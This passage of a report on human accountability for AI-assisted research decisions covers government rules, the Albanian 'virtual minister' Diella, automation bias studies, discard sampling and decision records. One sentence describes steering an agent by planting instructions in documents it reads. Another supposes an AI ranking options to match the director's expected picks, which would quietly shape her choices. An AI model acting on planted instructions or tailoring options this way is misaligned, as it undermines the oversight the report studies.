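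Two people may also answer for different decisions about the same project. The safety officer can decide whether the laboratory can handle a solvent, while the director decides whether to fund the battery separator. Naming both is useful because the board knows what to ask each of them. If the company can't write down a separate question for each person, it should either remove a name or state that each answers for everything.

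*What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) reports another objection, from a focus group of software architects. They agreed that a human must always be accountable, but one participant doubted that anyone would accept a single person answering for a huge system run by AI. Two suggested alternatives were for the AI supplier to compensate people for damage, or for the organisation to employ enough staff to oversee the system properly.

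The objection is weaker if the director is named for only three choices a quarter. She would still need the staff, because someone has to check hazardous recipes and watch the agents.

### The person and the company

Naming a person does not release the company from responsibility. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that courts are concluding, under different legal doctrines, that companies that design, train and deploy AI systems bear meaningful responsibility for what those systems do. It treats an AI system's output as the combined product of everyone who contributed intentions to it, so a court can use its usual tools to divide responsibility among them. On this view, both the vendor and the materials company could owe the technician money for the gas leak, regardless of who signed for the cement project.

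The company still needs to name a person, because although it can pay damages, only a person can explain the thinking behind a decision. British financial regulation already holds named senior managers accountable alongside their firms. The materials company should state in the director's contract that she must explain her decisions and may lose her post for careless work, while the company pays for injuries. Without that term, a frightened director might refuse every project with a serious hazard, including those worth the risk.

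### What governments ask for

Governments have begun to specify who should answer for AI systems. Besides Singapore's framework, the main examples are Article 26 of the EU's AI Act (reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*) and the Australian government's policy for the responsible use of AI in government. New Zealand's guidance for public servants, Digital.govt.nz's *Accountability, responsibility and GenAI*, contrasts with these.

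| Rule | Who is named | For what | Whether it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework, version 1.5 | Nobody individually; it gives duties to leaders, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users | Deploying and overseeing AI agents | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | People chosen by the organisation that uses the system | Oversight of a high-risk AI system | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
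| Australia's policy | Accountable officials, and owners of particular uses of AI | Putting the policy into effect, and the particular use | Yes, for most federal agencies, as government policy |
| New Zealand's guidance | Nobody | Checking what generative AI produces | No |

None of these rules requires anyone to name the person who chooses the direction. They concern the AI system and how people use it, so a company could follow all of them and still have nobody accountable for choosing cement.

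Singapore launched its framework for agentic AI in January 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes the framework as guidance and says humans are ultimately accountable. IMDA published version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it in June.

The framework divides duties by level. Leaders, such as board members and heads of department, set the goals for using agents and decide which uses to permit. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents. Cybersecurity teams set baseline protections and attack the system to find weaknesses. Users must complete training, follow the policies and report faults. The research director most closely matches the head of department, though IMDA has in mind leaders who decide what agents may do, rather than which of the agents' proposals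 to fund.

IMDA also recommends checkpoints at which an agent must wait for a person's approval:

- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare.
- Irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently or making a payment.
- Unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- Anything else the user specifies, such as purchases above a certain amount.

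For high-risk actions, the organisation can require the approver to write a justification before approving. At the materials company, an order for a substance the laboratory has never used would fall under at least one of these headings. The decision to work on cement might not fall under any, because the director makes it before any agent acts. One of IMDA's case studies, on the recruitment software company X0PA, is closer to a choice among options. X0PA keeps people in charge of both the shortlist and the final selection, while a less careful design would involve them only in the final selection.

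The accounting and consulting firm PwC provides another case. Its Singapore office built a system of three AI agents that drafts the research and analysis sections of internal reports. It divides the duties among four roles:

- The use-case owner confirms that the system serves a legitimate business need, and remains accountable for its responsible use and for proper human oversight.
- A technology risk team assesses the dangers and advises on controls.
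- The AI Factory, an internal unit, builds and monitors the system and manages changes to the model.
- Specialists who use the drafts check and approve them before anyone relies on them.

The division makes it clear that the specialist is responsible for an error in a draft and the owner for a decision to use the system for something unsuitable. But two of the four roles are held by groups, so someone asking who chose the model may get a department's name. A company copying the arrangement could name one person within each group. It would also have to add a role for deciding which reports are worth writing, since none of the four includes that.

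The EU requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to "natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. These requirements overlap with most of the criteria above, but they don't cover time or what happens when the person leaves. Organisations also don't have to publish anyone's name or choose only one person. The duty rests on the organisation, which must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents certain serious risks.

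The rule was due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed it with an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which came into force on 27 July. According to the National Law Review, stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, now have until 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, confirms that the new timetable covers the part of the Act containing Article 26. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the amendment did not change the article's wording on competent people.

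The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did relax a more general duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they need only take measures to support that understanding. From December 2027 an employer using AI to screen job applicants will therefore have a stricter duty towards the few people who oversee the system than towards the rest of its staff. A system that proposes research on cement is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the materials company would be adopting the standard voluntarily.

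Australia comes closest to naming individuals. Since 2024, its Digital Transformation Agency has required most federal agencies to designate accountable officials, who are responsible for implementing the government's AI policy. An agency may choose one official or divide the duties among several, and they need not be technology staff. These officials are not automatically responsible for every AI system in the agency. A revised policy, effective December 2025, adds accountable owners for particular uses of AI.

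A minister can ask the accountable official why an agency has no record of where it uses AI, and can ask the owner of a particular use about bad advice that system gave citizens. A materials company organised this way would have an official for its AI policy and an owner for the proposal system, but the research director might hold neither role.

Under New Zealand's guidance, public servants who use generative AI for decisions should involve a human and check that outputs are truthful and lawful. In its example, an employee who uses AI to summarise a long public document for a website tells a manager, asks a colleague to review the summary and checks it again before publishing. Three people are then involved, and the guidance does not specify which of them is accountable for a mistake. Leaving this open is tolerable for a web summary, which the agency can correct in minutes, but it is a poor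 model for committing a year of laboratory work.

### Programmers and authors

The developers of Linux, the software at the core of most servers and Android phones, require a person to take full responsibility for code that an AI helped write. They accept a change only if it carries a line saying who signed it off. By signing, a contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The project's rules for AI coding assistants forbid AI agents to add this line, because only a human can make the legal certification. The person who submits the code must also review it and check the licensing. A separate line can record which AI tool helped.

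Maintainers who pass the change towards the official version add their own sign-offs. This creates a chain of names, each tied to a particular act, which avoids some of the trouble with joint names. If a faulty change gets through, other developers can ask the contributor why they submitted it and the maintainer why they accepted it. Maintainers can enforce the rule without legislation by rejecting code that nobody has signed.

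Scientific journals reach a similar position through different reasoning. King explains that their policies generally don't allow AI systems to be listed as authors, because authors must approve the work and be accountable for it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many medical journals follow, requires each author to agree to answer for all aspects of the work and to make sure that someone investigates any question about its accuracy. A language model can't meet this requirement, because nobody can call on it years later to explain a suspicious graph.

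Excluding AI systems from authorship leaves open who should get credit for a success. Di Bella and colleagues would give it to the people or organisation that designed, implemented and authorised the use of AI. King thinks this could hide how a discovery happened if the system supplied the decisive hypothesis. He would list the system by name and version in the record of contributions, and keep human guarantors who answer for the integrity of the paper. The materials company's records can likewise state that the system proposed the cold-setting cement and that the director chose to fund it.

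Programmers and authors put their names to finished work, so a programmer can run the code before signing and an author can read the results. The research director commits the money before there are any results, so the board should ask her what she knew and what she checked when she decided.

### The person who presses the last button

The Linux rule makes whoever submits code fully responsible for it. King considers it too simple, in an automated laboratory, to hold the scientist who presses the final button responsible for everything the system does. A discovery made with AI depends on model developers, data suppliers, laboratory operators, institutions, funders and others. A model developer may know of a limitation that no user could detect, and an institution may approve a system without providing anyone to oversee it.

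King would assign responsibility according to each person's control over the action, knowledge of the risk or reasonable ability to foresee it, capacity to prevent the harm, and formal duties. Suppose the cement recipe went wrong because the vendor's database listed the additive as harmless, and the vendor had received complaints about that entry. The chemist who approved the recipe had control, since he could have rejected it, but he had no reason to doubt the entry. The vendor knew of the error and could have corrected it. By King's criteria, the vendor bears most of the responsibility, even though the chemist gave the final approval.

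Linux contributors are in a different position because they can read the code they submit. Their rule is fair for errors that a competent reviewer would find. It is harder to defend for a flaw that no reviewer could reasonably have noticed, though even then the contributor is a sensible person to ask first.

King proposes that an institution draw up a responsibility map before it deploys an autonomous system. The map lists who can authorise experiments, suspend the system, monitor the work, check its conclusions, investigate failures and report incidents, and who is legally and ethically responsible for the work. At the materials company, the director might authorise the cement project and the chemist might authorise any recipe with a new substance, while the safety officer could suspend the agents at any hour. Someone outside the project should investigate failures, because the director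 would otherwise be investigating her own choice.

The map makes the director's role smaller and easier to defend. She is accountable for an early decision, made while the company could still have chosen something else. King warns that putting a nominal approver at the end of an automated process can create an illusion of accountability. Whatever her title, a director who signs after the agents have planned the work and the company has bought the equipment would be a nominal approver.

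### Albania's virtual minister

Albania has made its prime minister answerable for an AI system. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an assistant on the government's online services portal, as a minister for artificial intelligence. He promised it would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that the constitution requires every minister to be a natural person.

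President Bajram Begaj's decree of 12 September appointed Rama and made him responsible for the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister, a piece of software called Diella. Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* gives this as the reason Diella was not among the ministers Begaj appointed three days later. The Albanian Government's list of that cabinet also states this responsibility beside Rama's name.

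Rama meets some of the criteria very well. He has the seniority to be heard and presumably the power to switch Diella off. He is unlikely to have the time or technical knowledge to examine what it does, and would depend on the state information agency that developed it. His responsibility is also vague, because it covers how the system functions but not any specific decision. A company that lost a tender would want to know who had chosen the winner and why. In October 2025, DW found no evidence that Diella had a real role in decisions, and the government had published nothing about Diella's training data or human supervision.

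Parliament did not get much of an account either. Rama told lawmakers that Diella was part of his responsibility under the decree and, according to the Albanian Government, asked for Diella to speak during his own time. In a video, the avatar then told them to judge it by its function. The session ended within minutes amid shouting. Regardless of the opposition's conduct, a prime minister who must answer for a system should explain it himself, since members of parliament can't question a video.

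Thirty-nine opposition members challenged the decrees, arguing that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given Rama a responsibility with no basis in law. A majority of the Constitutional Court rejected their request on 8 October 2026. Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026) reports that the decrees remain in force.

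The court did not endorse a machine as a minister. In the statement reproduced in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026), it held that using AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, or change who is responsible for them. It found that the disputed wording could have a legal effect on Rama individually but created no new powers or structures. It concluded that it could not review the decrees on any available ground. The members of parliament were not a party to a dispute between state bodies, and there was no constitutional office-holder whose appointment the court could examine.

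The ruling supports the usual position that officials keep their duties when they use software. An official who awards a contract on Diella's advice would still answer for the award. In addition, Rama is responsible for the system.

Anila Bisha, an actor, is suing the government, alleging that officials unlawfully used her face and voice for Diella's avatar, DW reports. Prosecutors are also investigating the information agency's former director over suspicions that tenders favoured certain companies, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. The suspicions are unproven and concern the agency's procurement, not anything Diella produced. Still, these disputes show why naming only Rama is not enough. He can answer for introducing the system, but questions about a particular tender or the use of an actor's face should go to someone who handled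 the matter.

### Director, team leader, vendor or chief executive

Suppose the materials company compares its four candidates and finds the following:

| What the person needs | Research director | Cement team leader | Vendor | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to refuse and stop | Can turn down any proposal and cancel any project | Can halt tests, but cannot choose another project | Can withdraw the software | Can refuse or stop anything |
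| Competence | Can compare projects across the laboratory | Knows cement best | Knows the model best | Knows the business best |
| Information | Sees the whole list and the agents' logs | Sees one project | Sees faults in the model | Sees summaries |
| Time | A few hours a week | Full time, on one project | None set aside | Very little |
| Seniority | Answers to the board | Answers to the director | Outside the company | Highest |
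| Continuity | Has a deputy, and the post continues | Leaves when the project ends | Leaves when the contract ends | The post continues |

The company should not hold the team leader accountable for the choice of project. He knows the most about cement, but he took charge after someone else had chosen the project, so he can explain why a test failed but not why the company passed over the separator. He also has a reason to keep the project alive, since his job depends on it. The company should instead make him accountable for how the work is done and let him halt any test he thinks unsafe.

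The vendor is responsible for the model's defects and for telling customers about known faults. It should not answer for the choice, because it doesn't know how much risk the company wants to take, has no authority over the company's money, and may gain from long simulations. A contact at the vendor who must reply to the director's questions would be more useful than making the vendor accountable for the decision.

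The chief executive has the power but would probably read a one-page summary and sign whatever the director recommended. The record would then name someone who had not compared the proposals. The chief executive should answer for earlier decisions, such as using the AI system, appointing the director and giving her enough staff. In a company of twelve people, however, the chief executive may read the proposals personally. Even in a large company, a project that would take half the research budget could endanger the whole firm, so the chief executive or the board should make that choice and answer for it.

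Given the powers in the table, the research director is the right person to name for the ordinary quarterly selection. The company should check that she has these powers in practice. If she needs the chief executive's consent to turn down a proposal or cancel a project, the chief executive is making the decision. The company should either remove that requirement or record the choice under the chief executive's name.

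## Giving the person a real choice among many options

A research director who has the power to refuse any proposal and stop any project may still decide very little if the AI system knows far more than she does about its 400 proposals. Economists have studied the same problem between managers and their staff.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions). For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but the board may follow the top executives, who often approve whatever their divisions propose.

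In their model, a superior hires a subordinate to investigate several projects that look alike at first, at least one of which would do her serious harm. She learns what all the projects are worth with probability E, and he learns it with probability e. If she is informed, she picks her favourite, whatever he recommends. If only he is informed, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, since a blind choice of her own might be the harmful one. If neither is informed, nothing goes ahead. Her expected benefit is

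EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where B is the value to her of her favourite project and g(E) is the cost of informing herself. The term α, which is above 0 and at most 1, measures how far their interests agree. It is the fraction of B that she can expect from his favourite project.

Suppose the research director has a 20% chance of being informed (E = 0.2) and the AI system a 90% chance (e = 0.9):

| Who is informed | What happens | Calculation | Share of choices |
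|---|---|---|---|
| The director | She picks her own favourite | 0.2 | 20% |
| Only the system | She approves its proposal | 0.8 × 0.9 | 72% |
| Neither | Nobody decides | 0.8 × 0.1 | 8% |

The director has formal authority over every choice, but she knows enough to settle only one in five herself. How much this matters depends on α. If her favourite project is worth $1 million, she can expect $848,000 when α is 0.9 and $560,000 when α is 0.5, before subtracting the cost of informing herself. Raising E by one percentage point would add $1,900 in the first case and $5,500 in the second, so her own reading is worth more when she has less reason to think the system's favourites are good for the company.

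Longer lists lower E. If the director has time to study 20 proposals properly and picks them at random, she has a 50% chance of studying the best one on a list of 40, but only a 5% chance on a list of 400. She can improve her odds by reading the 20 the system ranks highest, but then she is relying on its knowledge. Aghion and Tirole describe a similar overload in superiors who have many subordinates and so can pay less attention to each. They also show that superiors investigate less when a decision is urgent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) likewise says it is crucial to establish how many AI agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors.

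### Where the comparison with a subordinate fails

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him has less reason to investigate, so he works harder when she is too busy to interfere. They conclude that a firm does best with a somewhat overloaded superior. An AI system doesn't investigate less when the director reads its proposals closely, so the company doesn't have this reason to keep her busy.

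The subordinate in the model also admits when he knows nothing, and then recommends doing nothing. An AI system asked for a ranking will usually give one, however little information it has. The person could therefore end up approving a guess in the 8% of choices that go undecided in the table.

Employers can bring a subordinate's interests closer to their own through recruitment, training and the promise of promotion. They have less influence over a commercial AI model. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta 20 business decisions with two options each and tried to reverse their recommendations by changing the context. He could compare Meta's Llama before and after alignment training, which adjusts a model towards values its developer chooses, such as safety and honesty. The training made Llama much less able to change its recommendation, even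 when the context justified a change, and shifted which stakeholders it favoured. The commercial models were about as rigid as the trained Llama, or more so.

Some of this rigidity is useful, since a company should not be able to make a model ignore every safety concern. But it means the director could rewrite her ranking rule and get nearly the same list. She can check for this by asking for a second ranking with the opposite priorities, such as low risk instead of high value, and counting how many proposals change position.

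Outsiders can also influence an AI system more easily than they can influence an employee. Dykstra points out that anyone who can affect what an agent reads, for instance by planting instructions in a document, may be able to steer its interpretation. The materials company's system reads the published literature, so a solvent manufacturer could try this with a paper of its own.

An uninformed director can still usefully withhold approval. Aghion and Tirole note that if some projects would lose money, a superior can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate shows her information that rules those projects out. This works only with information she can verify, which they call hard information, such as a frost test result rather than a confident paragraph from the system.

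### Automation bias

The superior in the model approves a proposal only when she has no better information. Real people also accept recommendations that conflict with what they know or could easily check, a tendency called automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

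Not every mistake made with an AI system comes from automation bias, since the person might have made it anyway. Researchers can isolate the bias by recording people's judgements before and after they see the advice, and counting how often people abandon a correct judgement for wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, takes this measure from an earlier review. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that people can also ignore good advice, often because of past false alarms. The director should therefore aim to accept good advice as well as reject bad advice, so a high rate of refusal is not by itself a sign of success.

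In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are unable to perform the oversight these policies expect of them. As a result, he argued, the policies gave governments an excuse to use faulty algorithms. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before relying on it. Most of his own evidence concerned tools such as risk scores, which did not come with fluent written arguments for their recommendations.

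Among experiments on people working with AI, the closest to choosing directions is *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025). In it, 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations, making 3,002 decisions in all. Some worked without AI, some saw its recommendations, and some saw recommendations with written reasons. Those with AI were 19% more likely than those without it to agree with its recommendations, especially when rejecting an idea.

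Both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it, so much of this deference was justified. The written reasons increased deference further without improving the decisions, and there were signs that they led people to reject more unconventional ideas with high potential. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade-press report on the research, adds that the AI led evaluators to go against an expert panel and pass up promising innovations. A director could reject the cold-setting cement in the same way, because it is novel but hard to make.

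Other experiments had mixed results on whether explanations improve accuracy. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also found that written explanations somewhat increased people's reliance on AI predictions without substantially changing their accuracy. But in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answering questions from the American law school admission test were right 72.5% of the time with a language model's explanations and 48.5% with its answers alone. Even with the explanations, they answered correctly less than half the time when the model was wrong.

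The difference may depend on how easily people can check what they read. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with working it out alone. Someone taking a test can check an explanation against the question, but the director can't check a forecast about cement until the laboratory has made some.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied how people check simpler outputs. They asked 2,784 people to review ten figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors among them. Some participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. They missed more errors than the others but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy hardly changed.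 Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. A small bonus for the most accurate tenth had no clear effect.

Participants in that experiment caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the emissions reporting rules. A faulty research proposal is more likely to have the second kind of error. For example, its arithmetic may be correct even though its author has misjudged whether builders want the product.

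These results support Green's demand for evidence more than they support general pessimism about oversight. People miss many AI errors, but how many depends on the task and what the organisation asks them to do. The problem may also grow as systems improve. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who find that more reliable AI can make it harder and more expensive to motivate the people overseeing it.

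### What the list includes, orders and omits

Even a director who checks every proposal she reads is choosing from a list that the system made. Management writers call a system that makes such lists an intelligent choice architecture. MIT Sloan's *What is intelligent choice architecture?* defines it as a system that combines generative and predictive AI to create, refine, prioritise and present choices for human decision-makers.

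In *The Great Power Shift*, Schrage and Kiron (2025) argue that such systems move power from the people who make decisions to those who design the options. For example, the drug company Sanofi uses AI to help its leaders move money away from failing research projects that they might otherwise keep funding because of what they have already spent. In a longer report, *Winning With Intelligent Choice Architectures* (2025), they describe a logistics company whose AI system plans routes that save fuel partly by giving lower priority to deliveries to valuable customers, a trade-off that no manager knowingly chose. They warn that systems can become "de facto policy makers" when nobody is responsible for how the systems frame the options.

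Schrage and Kiron are mostly enthusiastic, and claim that organisations get better results when AI gives them a set of choices instead of a single answer. They base this on interviews with executives, without a comparison group, and the IT company Tata Consultancy Services sponsored the research. Their warning is more persuasive than this claim, because the warning does not help to sell such systems and the logistics example shows how the problem arises.

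A list can steer the director first by what it includes. If 15 of the 20 shortlisted proposals are variations on a concrete additive, she has about six directions to choose from. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026) report that researchers notice this sameness. In their study, 15 researchers, most of them doctoral students, thought aloud while using AI tools to explore literature and develop research questions. Seven found the output too broad or generic to support original work.

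The order of the list also matters. For *In Google We Trust* (2007), Bing Pan and colleagues secretly rearranged Google's search results for some students, who still tended to click on the links near the top, even when their descriptions were less relevant. A director reading a ranked list of 20 may likewise overrate the first few and be tired by the time she reaches the last few.

Omissions are the hardest to detect. One of Gautam and colleagues' participants could not understand how a tool selected papers after a search, and so could not tell whether something was left out by design or by accident. Nine of the 15 participants worried about where the tools got their information or how they chose it. To compensate, all 15 relied on signs such as a familiar author or a respected journal. These help filter out bad papers, but they would also steer a director towards directions she already knows.

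The study shows how researchers experience these tools, but it did not measure whether the tools led them to choose worse directions. Still, a director who sees only a shortlist is even less likely to notice an omission than a researcher who can search the literature.

### A procedure for choosing

The materials company could reduce the system's influence with six steps:

1. Before the system produces its list, the director writes down her criteria and a few ideas of her own.
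2. She asks for a shortlist of proposals that differ from one another.
3. A colleague or a different AI system ranks the proposals without seeing the first ranking.
4. She reads a random sample of the discarded proposals.
5. She gives written reasons for accepting or refusing each proposal on the shortlist.
6. The company tracks how often she refuses the top suggestion.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. The first step resembles what psychologists call cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept an answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that people rely less on wrong AI advice if they have to decide before seeing it. The director can't judge 400 proposals in advance, but she can write down three directions she would fund without the system, and then ask whether the system's top-ranked proposals are better.

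Written criteria also let her check whether her judgements have changed. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, collected 7,938 ratings from 63 active researchers in two waves and found that their judgements of ideas changed over time. If the director writes down in January that a project must produce a sample within six months, she will at least notice in March if she makes an exception. The study does not show that writing criteria down improves the final choice.

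To make the shortlist more varied, the company could have the system group the 400 proposals by the problem they address and include no more than two from each group. Some of the proposals included this way would have lower scores, which is a drawback if the scores are accurate. But the director would compare cement with batteries and sealants instead of comparing 15 additives. Lane and colleagues' findings about unconventional ideas suggest that this variety matters, but their study did not test a more varied list.

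Better evidence supports getting a second opinion on a single ranking, though it comes from human reviewers. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees independently judge the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of them, and each rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted. Whether a proposal makes the shortlist may depend just as much on who ranked it.

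If the second ranker is an AI system, it should come from another vendor, because Park's experiments suggest that a vendor's training affects which stakeholders a model favours. Two systems may still share errors learned from the same literature, so their agreement is weak evidence that a proposal is good. A colleague who is sceptical of AI may be a better choice, given how such people performed in Beck and colleagues' experiment. If the two shortlists share 12 proposals, the director can begin with the eight that only the second ranker chose.

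### What 20 discarded proposals can show

The second ranking may miss the same good proposals as the first, so the director should also look at the proposals the system rejected. Similarly, when software sorts documents for a court case, lawyers read a random sample of those it marked as irrelevant to estimate how many relevant ones it missed.

Suppose the director draws 20 of the 380 discarded proposals at random, reads them and finds none that deserved a place on the shortlist. She might conclude that the system had discarded nothing of value. To see how much the sample really shows, suppose that 50 of the 380 are worthwhile. The other 330 are not, so the chance that the first one she draws is worthless is 330/380. If it is, the chance for the second is 329/379, and so on. The chance that all 20 are worthless is

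330/380 × 329/379 × … × 311/361 ≈ 0.055

or about 5.5%. To rule out a number of worthwhile proposals at 95% confidence, this chance has to be below 5%. For 51 worthwhile proposals it is about 5.2%, and for 52 it is about 4.9%. The director can therefore rule out 52 or more, but there could still be about 50 worthwhile proposals among the discards, which is more than twice as many as on her shortlist.

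Larger samples show more, but reading takes time. At 30 minutes a proposal, a sample with nothing worthwhile in it would give these results:

| Discards read | Time needed | Worthwhile discards she still can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 hours | Up to 51 |
| 60 | 30 hours | Up to 17 |
| 100 | 50 hours | Up to 9 |

The director could divide a larger sample among several colleagues. She could also combine results from several quarters. If she reads 20 discards every quarter and finds nothing worthwhile for a year, she has read 80, and can rule out an average of more than about 14 worthwhile discards a quarter. This works only if the proposals are of similar quality each quarter and neither the ranking rule nor the model changes. After a change, she has to start the count again.

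A small sample is better at revealing a bad ranking rule than at proving that a rule is good. If 19 of the discards are worthwhile, a sample of 20 has about a 65% chance of including at least one. If she found one, she still would not know exactly how many there are, but she would have good reason to examine why the rule discarded it and to read more of the discards.

The calculation assumes she recognises a worthwhile proposal when she reads it. If she knows the system rejected all 20, automation bias may lead her to agree. The company can avoid this by mixing the 20 discards with the 20 shortlisted proposals, removing the scores and asking her to judge all 40 before she learns which are which. But a sample of discards cannot include a direction the system never proposed, which is another reason for her to write down her own ideas first.

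### Reasons and refusals

The best evidence for any of the steps concerns written reasons. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, ran an experiment in a university data science course. Students wrote a short proposal for a data analysis and received eight suggestions for improving it from the language model GPT-4.1. The researchers had designed four of these to be flawed, for example by citing invented studies. Of the 129 students in the main comparison, about half had to justify each decision to accept or reject a suggestion, while the others only had to decide:

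| | Decision only | Decision with written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Students who gave reasons accepted far fewer flawed suggestions without accepting fewer sound ones. The differences in how many sound suggestions students accepted and in how many students accepted everything could be due to chance. The students were also revising coursework, with much less at stake than a year of laboratory work.

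Many of their reasons were poor. When they accepted a flawed suggestion, they most often justified it with vague praise such as "worth adding", and some repeated the AI's claims about its benefits. Someone should therefore read the director's reasons and send back any that would fit every proposal on the list. To give a useful reason for funding the cement, she would cite something specific, such as its frost tests, and state what result would have made her choose the battery separator instead.

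In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, people let more errors through when only a rejection meant extra work. This supports asking the person who decides to give reasons for accepting a proposal as well as for refusing one.

Aghion and Tirole suggest that one way to measure who has real authority is to count how often superiors overrule subordinates. They warn that this count can be misleading, because a subordinate may hold back proposals he expects his superior to reject. An AI system that learns from the director's past choices could have a similar effect by ranking first whatever she is likely to pick. She would then rarely refuse its top suggestion, but her own preferences would have shaped the list. A low refusal rate is a warning sign worth investigating, but it does not by itself show that she has stopped thinking.

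The system also makes only four top suggestions a year, too few for the company to learn much from how often the director refuses them. A director who refuses 25% of them on average would still refuse none in about one year out of three. The company can learn more from all 12 projects that she funds in a year. If three of the 20 proposals on each shortlist are the system's favourites, someone choosing 12 projects at random would pick about two favourites a year. A director who picks 11 may have good reasons, since the system's favourites should be better than average. The company can compare those 11 with the judgements she made before she saw the scores. If she already favoured most of them, she and the system probably agree. If she changed her mind about most of them after seeing the scores, the system probably has more real authority over the company's research than she does.

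## Recording the choice and judging it afterwards

The materials company can compare the director's choices with her earlier judgements only if someone wrote those judgements down at the time, because memory is a poor substitute for a written record. In experiments that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who knew how an event had turned out overestimated how predictable it had been. If the board asks the director in two years why she funded the cement, everyone will already know whether it sold, and that knowledge may distort how they judge her decision.

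### The decision record

*Who Can Say No?* proposes a record that people write before they act on a decision. The proposal is mainly for companies that build the most advanced AI, but it would also have hospitals, banks and manufacturers keep such records when they act on what an AI system tells them. The record has five stages. For the cold-setting cement, the company might fill it in like this:

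| Stage | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who supplied the evidence | The AI system ranked the proposal 4th of 400. A laboratory chemist checked its main claim and noted that two of five frost tests on a similar mixture had failed. |
| Who challenged the decision beforehand, and what they said | The safety officer objected that the agents could substitute any additive they liked. A chemist on the sealants team doubted that builders would pay the extra cost. |
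| Who decided | The research director, on 15 January. She accepted the safety objection and limited the agents to approved substances. She overrode the cost objection because two builders had offered to test samples. |
| Whether the company can stop the project and undo it | She can cancel at any time. The company can recover $600,000 of the $1 million budget until the end of March, and almost nothing after it buys the mixing equipment. |
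| What happened afterwards | Blank until the reviews in April and July. |

The challenge has to come before the decision, from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the project going ahead. The sealants chemist meets that condition, but his team competes with cement for funding, so he may gain if the director turns the project down. The record should also state this conflict of interest and whether the director accepted, overrode or ignored each objection.

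Under the proposal, an independent supervisor reads the full record, and the public sees a summary that confirms the record exists and shows who was responsible for the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. The supervisor keeps challengers' names private so that junior staff can object without being punished, but anyone who overrode a warning is named. A company may withhold other details if it gives a reason and a time limit, but it may never hide the fact that a record exists. The materials company has no outside supervisor and would not want to tell competitors about its cement, so it could have its board read the full record and give its staff the summary.

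*Who Can Say No?* also proposes that organisations record the earlier decisions that made a later one inevitable. At the materials company, these include the goal the director gave the AI system and the rule it used to rank proposals. The company could usefully add the main alternatives she rejected and her estimate of the chance that the cement will succeed, though the paper's proposal does not include them.

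The paper warns against logging objections after the decision, which shows only that somebody heard them, and against keeping a record that has no consequences: "If the record can change nothing, the name is decoration." The board could act on the record without punishing anyone, for example by correcting the ranking rule, compensating someone or giving the safety officer more staff. The paper suggests counting how many decisions changed after a challenge, which is a better measure of control than the number of projects somebody stopped. By that measure, the cement record already contains one success, because the safety officer's objection changed what the agents may do.

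Nobody has yet shown that such records improve decisions about AI. The paper acknowledges that the theories it draws on do not show that its measures will work. It also discloses that three of its four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions.

### A register of running agents

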